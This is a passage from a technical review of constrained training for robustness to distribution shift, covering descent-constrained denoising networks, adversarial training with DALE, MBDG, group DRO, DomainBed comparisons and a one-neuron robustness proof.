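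UT gives the reverse result on the same dataset and at the same training level. The constrained network's error stays at about 15 at every depth, while the unconstrained network's falls from 15.4 with three layers to 12.4 with seven.

A wider comparison shows the same contrast. The next table lists how often a seven-layer network had a lower error than a three-layer network trained the same way.

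| Network | With constraints | Without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| DUST | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| UT | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Depth therefore helped unconstrained UT more reliably than constrained UT, possibly because all depths share the same α and f0, and every extra layer lowers the ceiling on the final loss. If UT's listed α of 5.50 is a misprint for 0.55, the ceiling for seven layers is less than a tenth of the ceiling for three, whether 0.55 is the share of the loss that each layer may retain or the share it must remove. If a network can't bring its loss down to the ceiling, part of its training goes toward constraints it can't satisfy. Tuning α and f0 separately for each depth would test this explanation.

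Because a designer can also choose the depth, comparing networks at the same depth can pair a good constrained network with an unconstrained one that nobody would use. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues highlight five-layer DUST on Avenue at a training level of 0.15, where the error is 48% lower with constraints (14.72) than without (28.27). When each network has its best depth, the difference is 6%, with an error of 14.33 for constrained DUST with seven layers and 15.26 for unconstrained DUST with three.

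When each version uses its best depth in every setting, constrained DUST is ahead in 13 of 15 comparisons, with a median reduction of 0.93. Constrained UT is ahead in only 6 of 15, so ordinary training is more often better for UT. This comparison selects depths by test error, whereas a designer would have to use validation data, but it treats both versions alike. Constrained training therefore still benefits DUST, though much less than the most striking figures suggest.

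### Runs that failed

Four constrained DUST networks ended with mean errors above 100:

| Dataset | Layers | Training level | With constraints | Without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD | 5 | 0.11 | 105.8 | 21.0 |
| ShanghaiTech | 7 | 0 | 131.1 | 19.2 |
| ShanghaiTech | 7 | 0.09 | 133.0 | 14.8 |
| ShanghaiTech | 7 | 0.11 | 138.4 | 13.5 |

The three ShanghaiTech networks had RMSEs above 127.5, the highest error a uniform mid-grey frame can have on a scale from 0 to 255. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues attribute such failures to primal-dual training that did not converge. All four failures occurred at training levels below those where the constrained networks did best, which again suggests that the shared settings did not suit every case.

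They plot the layer losses of the last run in the table. The vertical axis extends to 10²⁶, while the reference loss f0 for DUST is 3.1 million. Under the constraints, no layer's loss may exceed f0, so this network missed its limits by about 19 orders of magnitude. (An RMSE of 138 is far too small for an output that wrong. Either the loss exploded only in the middle layers, or the evaluation clips pixel values to the valid range.)

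A feasibility check would have caught this before any test on shifted data. It only requires running held-out video at the training noise level through the trained network and comparing the loss after each layer with the limit. The designer could then discard the network and train again with a smaller dual step. Here, an ordinary validation error would also have revealed the problem, because the network performed badly at every noise level.

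The check could be more useful for milder failures. Constrained seven-layer DUST on UCSD has an error of 22.6 at a training level of 0.11, but 13.0 at 0.09 and 12.4 at 0.13. We can't tell from this error alone whether the multipliers failed to settle or the network met its constraints and still denoised badly, but we could tell from the layer losses.

The overall result for DUST depends on whether the failed runs are included. Over all 45 comparisons, the constrained networks' error is on average 5.2 higher than the unconstrained networks'. Without the four failures, their average error is 5.0 lower. Excluding the failures is reasonable when judging how well a usable constrained network performs, since nobody would deploy the failed ones. But a failure rate of 4 in 45 is a real drawback, because each failure means another training run.

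Unconstrained DUST also failed with seven layers and a training level of 0.13, where its mean error was 63.3 on Avenue and 62.9 on UCSD. Leaving the noise in would give a mean error of only 62 even for footage with the highest possible contrast, half black and half white, so these two networks were worse than no denoising. Excluding them and the four constrained failures reduces the average advantage of constrained DUST from 5.0 to 2.7.

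ERM has no multipliers, so they cannot explain the two unconstrained failures. Deep DUST networks seem to be hard to train in general. Nearly all video runs used a step size of 0.0003 for the network's parameters. The only exception Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues list is a step size of 0.000008 for a nine-layer DUST on Avenue, a depth missing from the results table. With a smaller step size, the seven-layer unconstrained networks might also have trained successfully, which would reduce the advantage of constrained training.

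### A separate dictionary for every layer

Besides the constraints, the two versions of DUST differ in their dictionaries, the only part that training changes. Unconstrained DUST learns one dictionary for all layers, while constrained DUST learns a separate one for each layer, so a seven-layer constrained network has seven times as many trainable parameters as its unconstrained counterpart. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues chose separate dictionaries because these improved the constrained networks' performance, but do not say by how much.

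This affects the comparison of depths most. Each additional layer gives constrained DUST a new dictionary to learn, but in unconstrained DUST it only repeats the same step. The constrained networks' error could therefore fall with depth because they gain parameters, even if the descent constraints contributed nothing.

Sharing one dictionary could also make deep networks less stable. A DUST layer corrects its codes with something close to a gradient step, which overshoots if the dictionary's entries become too large for the step size. When layers share a dictionary, they all overshoot in the same way and the errors multiply, whereas a later layer with its own dictionary can learn to compensate. This might explain why unconstrained DUST gets much worse with seven layers on Avenue and UCSD, although the published results don't test it.

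Training an unconstrained DUST with separate dictionaries would show how much of the difference is due to the constraints. A constrained DUST with a single dictionary would be a useful second control.

The comparison is cleaner for ViT, because a standard vision transformer has separate weights in each layer with or without constraints, and none of its runs failed. On UCSD, the constrained version was better at all five training levels, by 0.3 to 1.9. On Avenue and ShanghaiTech, the two versions differed by at most 0.55 in either direction.

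## Benchmark studies of constraints that describe the shift

Designers who know something about how the data may change can build that knowledge into the constraints. They can limit the loss on perturbed inputs, require the same prediction before and after a transformation, or limit the loss on each group in the data. A descent constraint contains no information about how the data may change.

### The worst perturbation of each input

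An attacker can change the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing but the network misclassifies it. Adversarial training prepares a network for this by minimising the loss at the worst permitted change to each training example:

minimise the average over examples of [max over δ of the loss at x + δ]

where δ is the change to the input x. Finding the maximum is difficult, because a search that follows the gradient can stop at a perturbation that is only locally the worst. The resulting networks also tend to be less accurate on clean images.

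In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) address the lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs by requiring the average loss on those inputs to be at most ρ. They also replace the maximum loss over perturbations with infinitely many constraints. Each example x has its own number t, and the loss at x + δ must be at most t for every permitted perturbation δ. Training minimises the average t.

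Every δ then has its own multiplier. For each example, the multipliers must add up to one, because otherwise changing t could lower the Lagrangian without limit. They therefore form a probability distribution over perturbations, and the search for the worst δ becomes a search for the worst distribution q(δ). The paper derives this formula for it:

q(δ) = max(0, loss at x + δ − c) / s

Here s makes the total probability one, and perturbations with a loss below the cut-off c have probability zero. Suppose the loss rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the permitted perturbations. Its average under q is 0.67 with c = 0 and 0.9 with c = 0.7, and it approaches the maximum of 1 only as c approaches 1. The paper calls the formula an exact solution, but in this example any fixed c below 1 gives a milder problem than the true worst case. In practice, Robey and colleagues don't know the right cut-off and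 use c = 0.

Their algorithm, DALE, repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Move each δ several times in the direction that raises the logarithm of the loss. Add random noise each time, and bring δ back if it leaves the permitted range.
2. Take a primal step that lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs plus λ times the loss on the clean inputs.
3. Take a dual step: λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ × [average clean loss − ρ]).

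The noise in step 1 makes the perturbations approximate random draws from q. Without the noise, the step is close to PGD (projected gradient descent), the standard method for finding adversarial perturbations.

The main test used CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The attack on the trained networks was 20-step PGD. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training, and the last three rows show DALE with λ fixed throughout training.

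| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed λ = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed λ = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

With ρ = 0.8, DALE was better than TRADES and MART on both measures. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 1.0 increased accuracy under attack by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 points, so a designer can use the constraint to adjust the trade-off but not to remove it. Even the most accurate DALE network was 8 points less accurate than ERM on clean images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 work that includes this study as a chapter, still describes the trade-off as fundamental.

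Robey and colleagues conclude that DALE's robustness depends on updating the multiplier during training, but their results support this only weakly. A fixed weight of 0.1 gave higher accuracy than DALE with ρ = 0.5, both on clean images and under attack. Compared with DALE at ρ = 0.8, it was 1.4 points better on clean images and 0.6 points worse under attack. It was also the smallest weight they tried, and accuracy under attack generally rose as the weight fell, so a smaller weight might have come close to DALE's best result. The table does not report variation between runs.

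The multiplier behaved as intended, growing until the clean loss met its limit and then shrinking, although this may matter little for the trained network.

These tests show robustness to the type of change the designers specified in advance. The test-time attack used the same set of permitted changes as training, and the researchers chose settings by accuracy under PGD. A network that withstands tiny, deliberate pixel changes could still fail on images from a new hospital.

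### Invariance to a learned transformation

Designers who have data from several hospitals can learn how the data differ between hospitals. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) uses this approach for domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several domains (such as hospitals) and has to work in one it has never seen.

They assume that a function G(x, e) gives the appearance of x in domain e, and that the relation between the underlying x and its label is the same everywhere. A network is invariant if its prediction for G(x, e) equals its prediction for x in every domain. Its loss is then the same in all of them, so there is no need to search for the worst domain. What remains is ordinary training under a constraint, which they relax to

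minimise the average loss

subject to average distance between the predictions for x and G(x, e) ≤ ε, for every domain e

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On one benchmark, ε was 0.025. This limit is strict, since with two classes, changing the predicted probability of one class from 90% to 80% already gives a distance of 0.037.

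Invariance can also discard useful information. Suppose one hospital's stain hides the difference between cell types A and B, and another's hides the difference between B and C. An invariant network must give the same prediction for A and B everywhere, and for B and C, so it can't distinguish A from C at any hospital, although a network without this restriction could.

Nobody can write down a formula for the difference between two hospitals' slides, so Robey and colleagues learn G from the training domains with MUNIT, an image translation network. MUNIT separates a picture into its content and a code for its style. Drawing a random code and combining it with the same content gives a new version of the picture, with different colours, for example. Their algorithm, MBDG, then works as follows:

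1. Create a transformed version of every image in the batch.
2. Compute the classification loss on the original images and the average distance between the predictions for the original and transformed images.
3. Take a primal step on the loss plus λ times the distance.
4. Take a dual step: λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ × [distance − ε]).

The theory uses a separate multiplier for each training domain, but the program uses one for all of them. The theory's duality bound has terms for the richness of the network, the number of samples and ε, but none for the difference between the training domains and the unseen ones. Training enforces the constraint only with transformations learned from the training domains, so if G can't produce the new hospital's colours, the constraint gives no direct protection against them.

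Two tests used natural shifts from the benchmark of Koh and colleagues: the tumour patches from different hospitals, and aerial images that the network has to classify by land use.

| Method | Tumour detection | Land use |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3% ± 9.9 | 51.3% ± 0.4 |
| IRM | 60.9% ± 15.3 | 51.1% ± 0.4 |
| CORAL | 59.2% ± 15.1 | 49.6% ± 0.5 |
| MBDG | 94.8% ± 0.4 | 52.3% ± 0.5 |

On tumour detection, MBDG scored more than 20 points higher than ERM and varied far less between runs. The slides differ mainly in colour and brightness, which MUNIT can imitate. On land use, MBDG improved on ERM by only one point, perhaps because places differ in their buildings and landscape, which a change of style doesn't reproduce.

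It is harder to say how much of the 20 points comes from the constraint, because MBDG trains on recoloured slides and the comparison includes no ERM network trained on the same slides. When Robey and colleagues replaced MUNIT with standard augmentations such as random changes in colour or contrast, MBDG still did well, though not as well as with the learned transformation.

A test on coloured digits does include this control. In ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in two domains, which have correlations of 90% and 80%, but the relation reverses in a third. A network that ignores colour can reach 75% at most. Each column gives the accuracy on one domain after training on the other two:

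| Method | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| ERM with transformed images | 72.0 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| MBDG with transformed images in the main loss | 72.7 | 71.4 | 33.2 | 59.0 |
| MBDG with a fixed weight | 73.3 | 73.7 | 27.2 | 58.1 |
| MBDG | 73.7 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

The transformed images alone raised ERM's average by about 12 points, and the invariance term with a fixed weight raised it by about 21. Learning the multiplier added another 10 points. This gain came entirely from the reversed domain, where the fixed weight left the distance well above ε. The fixed weight was 5 points better on the +80% domain. Robey and colleagues report only one set of fixed-weight results, so a larger weight might have narrowed the gap.

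ColoredMNIST also violates the assumption that the domain changes only an image's appearance, because each digit's colour depends on its label. MBDG still worked because MUNIT could turn a red 5 into a green 5, and the constraint then forced the network to make similar predictions for both.

### A limit on every group's loss

If only the proportions of the groups change, as with the toxic comments in Koh and colleagues' benchmark, no new kind of input appears. A designer can then ask for a low loss on every group. Let F(g) be the expected loss on group g, and require all of these losses to stay under a common limit t that is as low as possible:

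minimise t

subject to F(g) ≤ t for every group g

The Lagrangian is

t + sum over g of λ(g) × [F(g) − t] = [1 − sum of λ(g)] × t + sum over g of λ(g) × F(g)

If the multipliers add up to less than one, making t very negative lowers this without limit. If they add up to more than one, making t very large does the same. The dual problem therefore allows only multipliers that add up to one, and t disappears. Writing q(g) for these group weights leaves

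maximise over q, minimise over the network: sum over g of q(g) × F(g)

The sum is the expected loss in a population where group g has the share q(g). For a given network, it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Limiting every group's loss therefore also limits the expected loss for every mixture of the groups.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study this problem under the name group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Each step of their algorithm does the following:

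1. Draw a group at random and an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η₂ × loss), then rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

If four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, one update for each group with a step size of 1 raises the last group's weight from 0.25 to 0.43. No weight can exceed one, so the weights can't grow without limit, as multipliers can in other constrained problems. The constraints are also always feasible, since the bound t can rise. The algorithm took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

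### Why perfect fitting defeats the constraint

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading clue predicts the label for most examples. In Waterbirds, which they assembled from existing photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rare group is blond men (1,387 of 162,770 images). In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task called MNLI earlier in this report, words such as "never" usually appear in pairs labelled as contradictions.

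The next table gives test accuracy on the worst group. A strong penalty means a penalty on the squared parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than usual.

| Dataset and training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
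| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Large networks can memorise their training data, and these classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, whichever method trained them. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, so is the largest one, and reweighting the losses hardly changes the training. A network can, for example, memorise 56 photographs of waterbirds on land without learning what these birds have in common. The errors come from the gap between training and test loss, which the constraint doesn't control.

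The paper says that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, but its own table shows a 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting all the training data. ERM then loses accuracy on the rare group, because errors there barely affect the average loss. Under the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% with ERM but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's training accuracy carries over to new images. On MultiNLI, penalties did not help, and only early stopping worked.

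Even then, the smallest Waterbirds group lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test, while the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples, which in effect sets a stricter limit for small groups. With C = 2, the loss of a group of 56 has to be 0.27 below the common limit, and the loss of a group of 3,500 only 0.03 below. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

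The same problem can affect any constraint on training losses, including descent constraints. If a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, satisfying the constraints is only weak evidence of how low its loss will be on new examples.

### Learned weights against fixed weights

Giving every group the same total weight is a simpler remedy. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ERM and group DRO after searching over penalties and stopping times for all three. They also applied the adjustment for small groups to group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

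| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, equal weights achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. On MultiNLI, they slightly reduced performance on the worst group, apparently because training gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Learned weights were more reliable because they respond to a group's difficulty as well as its size. The experiments with descent constraints on language models include no such comparison.

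Some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO when the loss is convex, but there may be no such weights when it is nonconvex. In the paper's counterexample, which has two data points and one parameter, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. The algorithm's convergence proof also requires convexity, and it applies to the average of the parameters over the run.

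The main practical limitation of group DRO is that it requires group labels in the training data. It protects against changes in the groups' proportions. If the groups are hospitals, this protection doesn't cover a new hospital, because its data isn't a mixture of the data from the old ones.

### DomainBed and the case for plain training

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) asked whether specialised methods beat ERM in unseen domains under the same conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. PACS, for example, has art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same classes, and each method trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. They compared nine methods, each with 20 random settings per test domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

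A designer in this situation has no validation data from the new domain, so the rule for choosing the settings is part of the method. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets under three such rules.

| Validation data | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
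| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 69.4% (MMD) |

No method improved on ERM's average by more than one point. The improvement was small even under the third rule, which is unrealistic because it uses data that a designer wouldn't have.

ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, with 85.7% on PACS compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the reasons are a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning, strong data augmentation and, on one dataset, more training data. The augmentation uses some knowledge of the shift, since randomly changing colours tends to make the network rely less on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that other methods might also improve with these techniques, and question whether recognising cartoons after training on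 photographs is a realistic task.

Group DRO's poor result on DomainBed is consistent with the work on Waterbirds, because the Waterbirds test groups were the same as the training groups, while DomainBed's test domain is always new. More than two thirds of group DRO's 1.5-point deficit under the first rule comes from one dataset, DomainNet.

The nine methods do not include MBDG, which came later and was partly a response to this result. On PACS, Robey and colleagues report 85.6% for MBDG, which they call the best known result, and 83.0% for ERM. Most of MBDG's advantage comes from sketches, where it scored 85.2% and ERM 74.8%. On art paintings, it was 2.6 points worse than ERM. Robey and colleagues chose their settings by leaving out one training domain at a time. In DomainBed, ERM reached 85.7% when settings were chosen using validation images from the training domains, so a designer who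 used that rule would have matched MBDG's reported accuracy with ERM.

The model-selection rule matters even more on ColoredMNIST. DomainBed reports an accuracy of 34.2% for ERM when each training domain is left out in turn, and 52.0% when the validation images come from the training domains. Against the higher figure, MBDG's advantage is about 16 points instead of 32, which is still large. With validation images from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2%, slightly more than MBDG's 68.5%. IRM therefore had good hyperparameter settings, but the training domains gave no reliable way to find them.

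The tumour detection results are harder to dismiss because DomainBed doesn't include that dataset. A constraint seems to help most when a learned transformation captures most of the difference between domains.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

DomainBed's numbers have proved hard to reproduce exactly. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) notes that the published code and random seeds generate different settings from those behind the published results. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists reported and reproduced accuracies side by side:

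| Method | PACS, reported | PACS, reproduced | VLCS, reported | VLCS, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 82.9% | 78.8% | 75.6% |

VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. On PACS, CORAL led the other method by 0.7 points in the original results but trailed it by 1.2 points in the reproduction. The reproduction changed each figure by more than the difference between the two methods, so a gain of one or two points on these datasets is weak evidence that a method works.

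The main finding has held up well enough that researchers still build on it. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls it pivotal and cites it as the reason for a similar comparison on data that combine several types of input, such as images and sound.

Recent studies use different models but reach much the same conclusion. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) reports that many current methods build on large pretrained models, and that CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, is among the most widely used. These models leave little room for improvement on the old benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a variant of ERM that uses a short description of each image's domain, such as "a pencil sketch". The variant beat ordinary ERM on PACS in most tests, but the gain was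 marginal or absent for the largest models, and its highest average was 98.6%.

A high score of this kind may not show robustness to an unfamiliar domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in the standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that CLIP may have seen similar images during pretraining. It proposes a harder test, in which CLIP is fine-tuned on ordinary photographs and then evaluated on larger changes in both appearance and classes.

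The gains from MBDG and group DRO date from before this change, so they may not carry over to the models designers would use now. Stain constraints could still help recent pathology models that perform poorly when the stain changes, but testing this would require comparing constrained training with well-tuned ERM on the same pretrained model.

### A proof for a single neuron

Benchmarks can't show that a method will work under every shift of a given kind. The duality results for constrained learning don't show this either, because they assume that training comes close to the global minimum of the Lagrangian. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for a complete primal-dual algorithm, but only for a model with one neuron.

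The neuron predicts σ(w·x), where x is the input, w a list of weights and σ a known function. Training has to find the weights that solve

minimise over w, maximise over p: average squared error under p − β × χ²(p, p₀)

where p₀ is the training distribution and p a shifted one. The term χ² is the average over p₀ of (r − 1)², where r is the probability of an example under p divided by its probability under p₀. Changing the shares of two groups from 50/50 to 75/25 gives a χ² of 0.25. Changing them from 5/95 to 50/50 gives about 4.3. A large β therefore restricts p to small shifts.

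If β is large enough, the worst distribution has a simple form:

r = 1 + (error on the example − average error) / (2β)

Examples with above-average errors gain weight in proportion to the excess. Substituting these weights into the objective gives the average error plus 1/(4β) times the variance of the errors. Robustness to small shifts therefore means keeping the errors even across examples.

Write w* for the best weights and OPT for their squared error on their worst distribution, p*. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm finds weights ŵ that satisfy

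‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C × OPT + ε

C is a constant that does not depend on the number of inputs d, and ε is a target accuracy that the user chooses. The algorithm needs roughly d/ε² examples and runs in polynomial time. A similar bound holds for the squared error on p*. If some neuron fits the shifted data perfectly, OPT is zero and the algorithm gets the error as close to zero as the user wants. Otherwise, the error can be several times the best possible. The bound isn't tighter because getting within ε of the optimum is known to take an impractical amount of time, even without any shift and with normally distributed inputs.

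The proof is difficult because standard analyses of primal-dual methods use the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent, and the squared error of even one neuron isn't convex in w. Li and colleagues instead use a property called sharpness, which means that outside a small region around w*, the error on p* grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from w*. This holds only for weights up to twice as long as w*, so they also prove that the algorithm never leaves that range. Earlier methods for nonconvex losses guarantee only that they reach a point with zero gradient, which may be a poor solution even for one neuron.

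The theorem assumes that the distribution p* is not too spread out and satisfies a margin-like condition, that β is large enough to keep the shift below a fixed size, and that σ is convex. The proof depends on measuring the shift by χ², so other measures would need a new argument.

Like group DRO, this approach only reweights the kinds of examples already in the training distribution. It covers a small enough rise in the share of a rare group, but not a stain that never occurs in that distribution.
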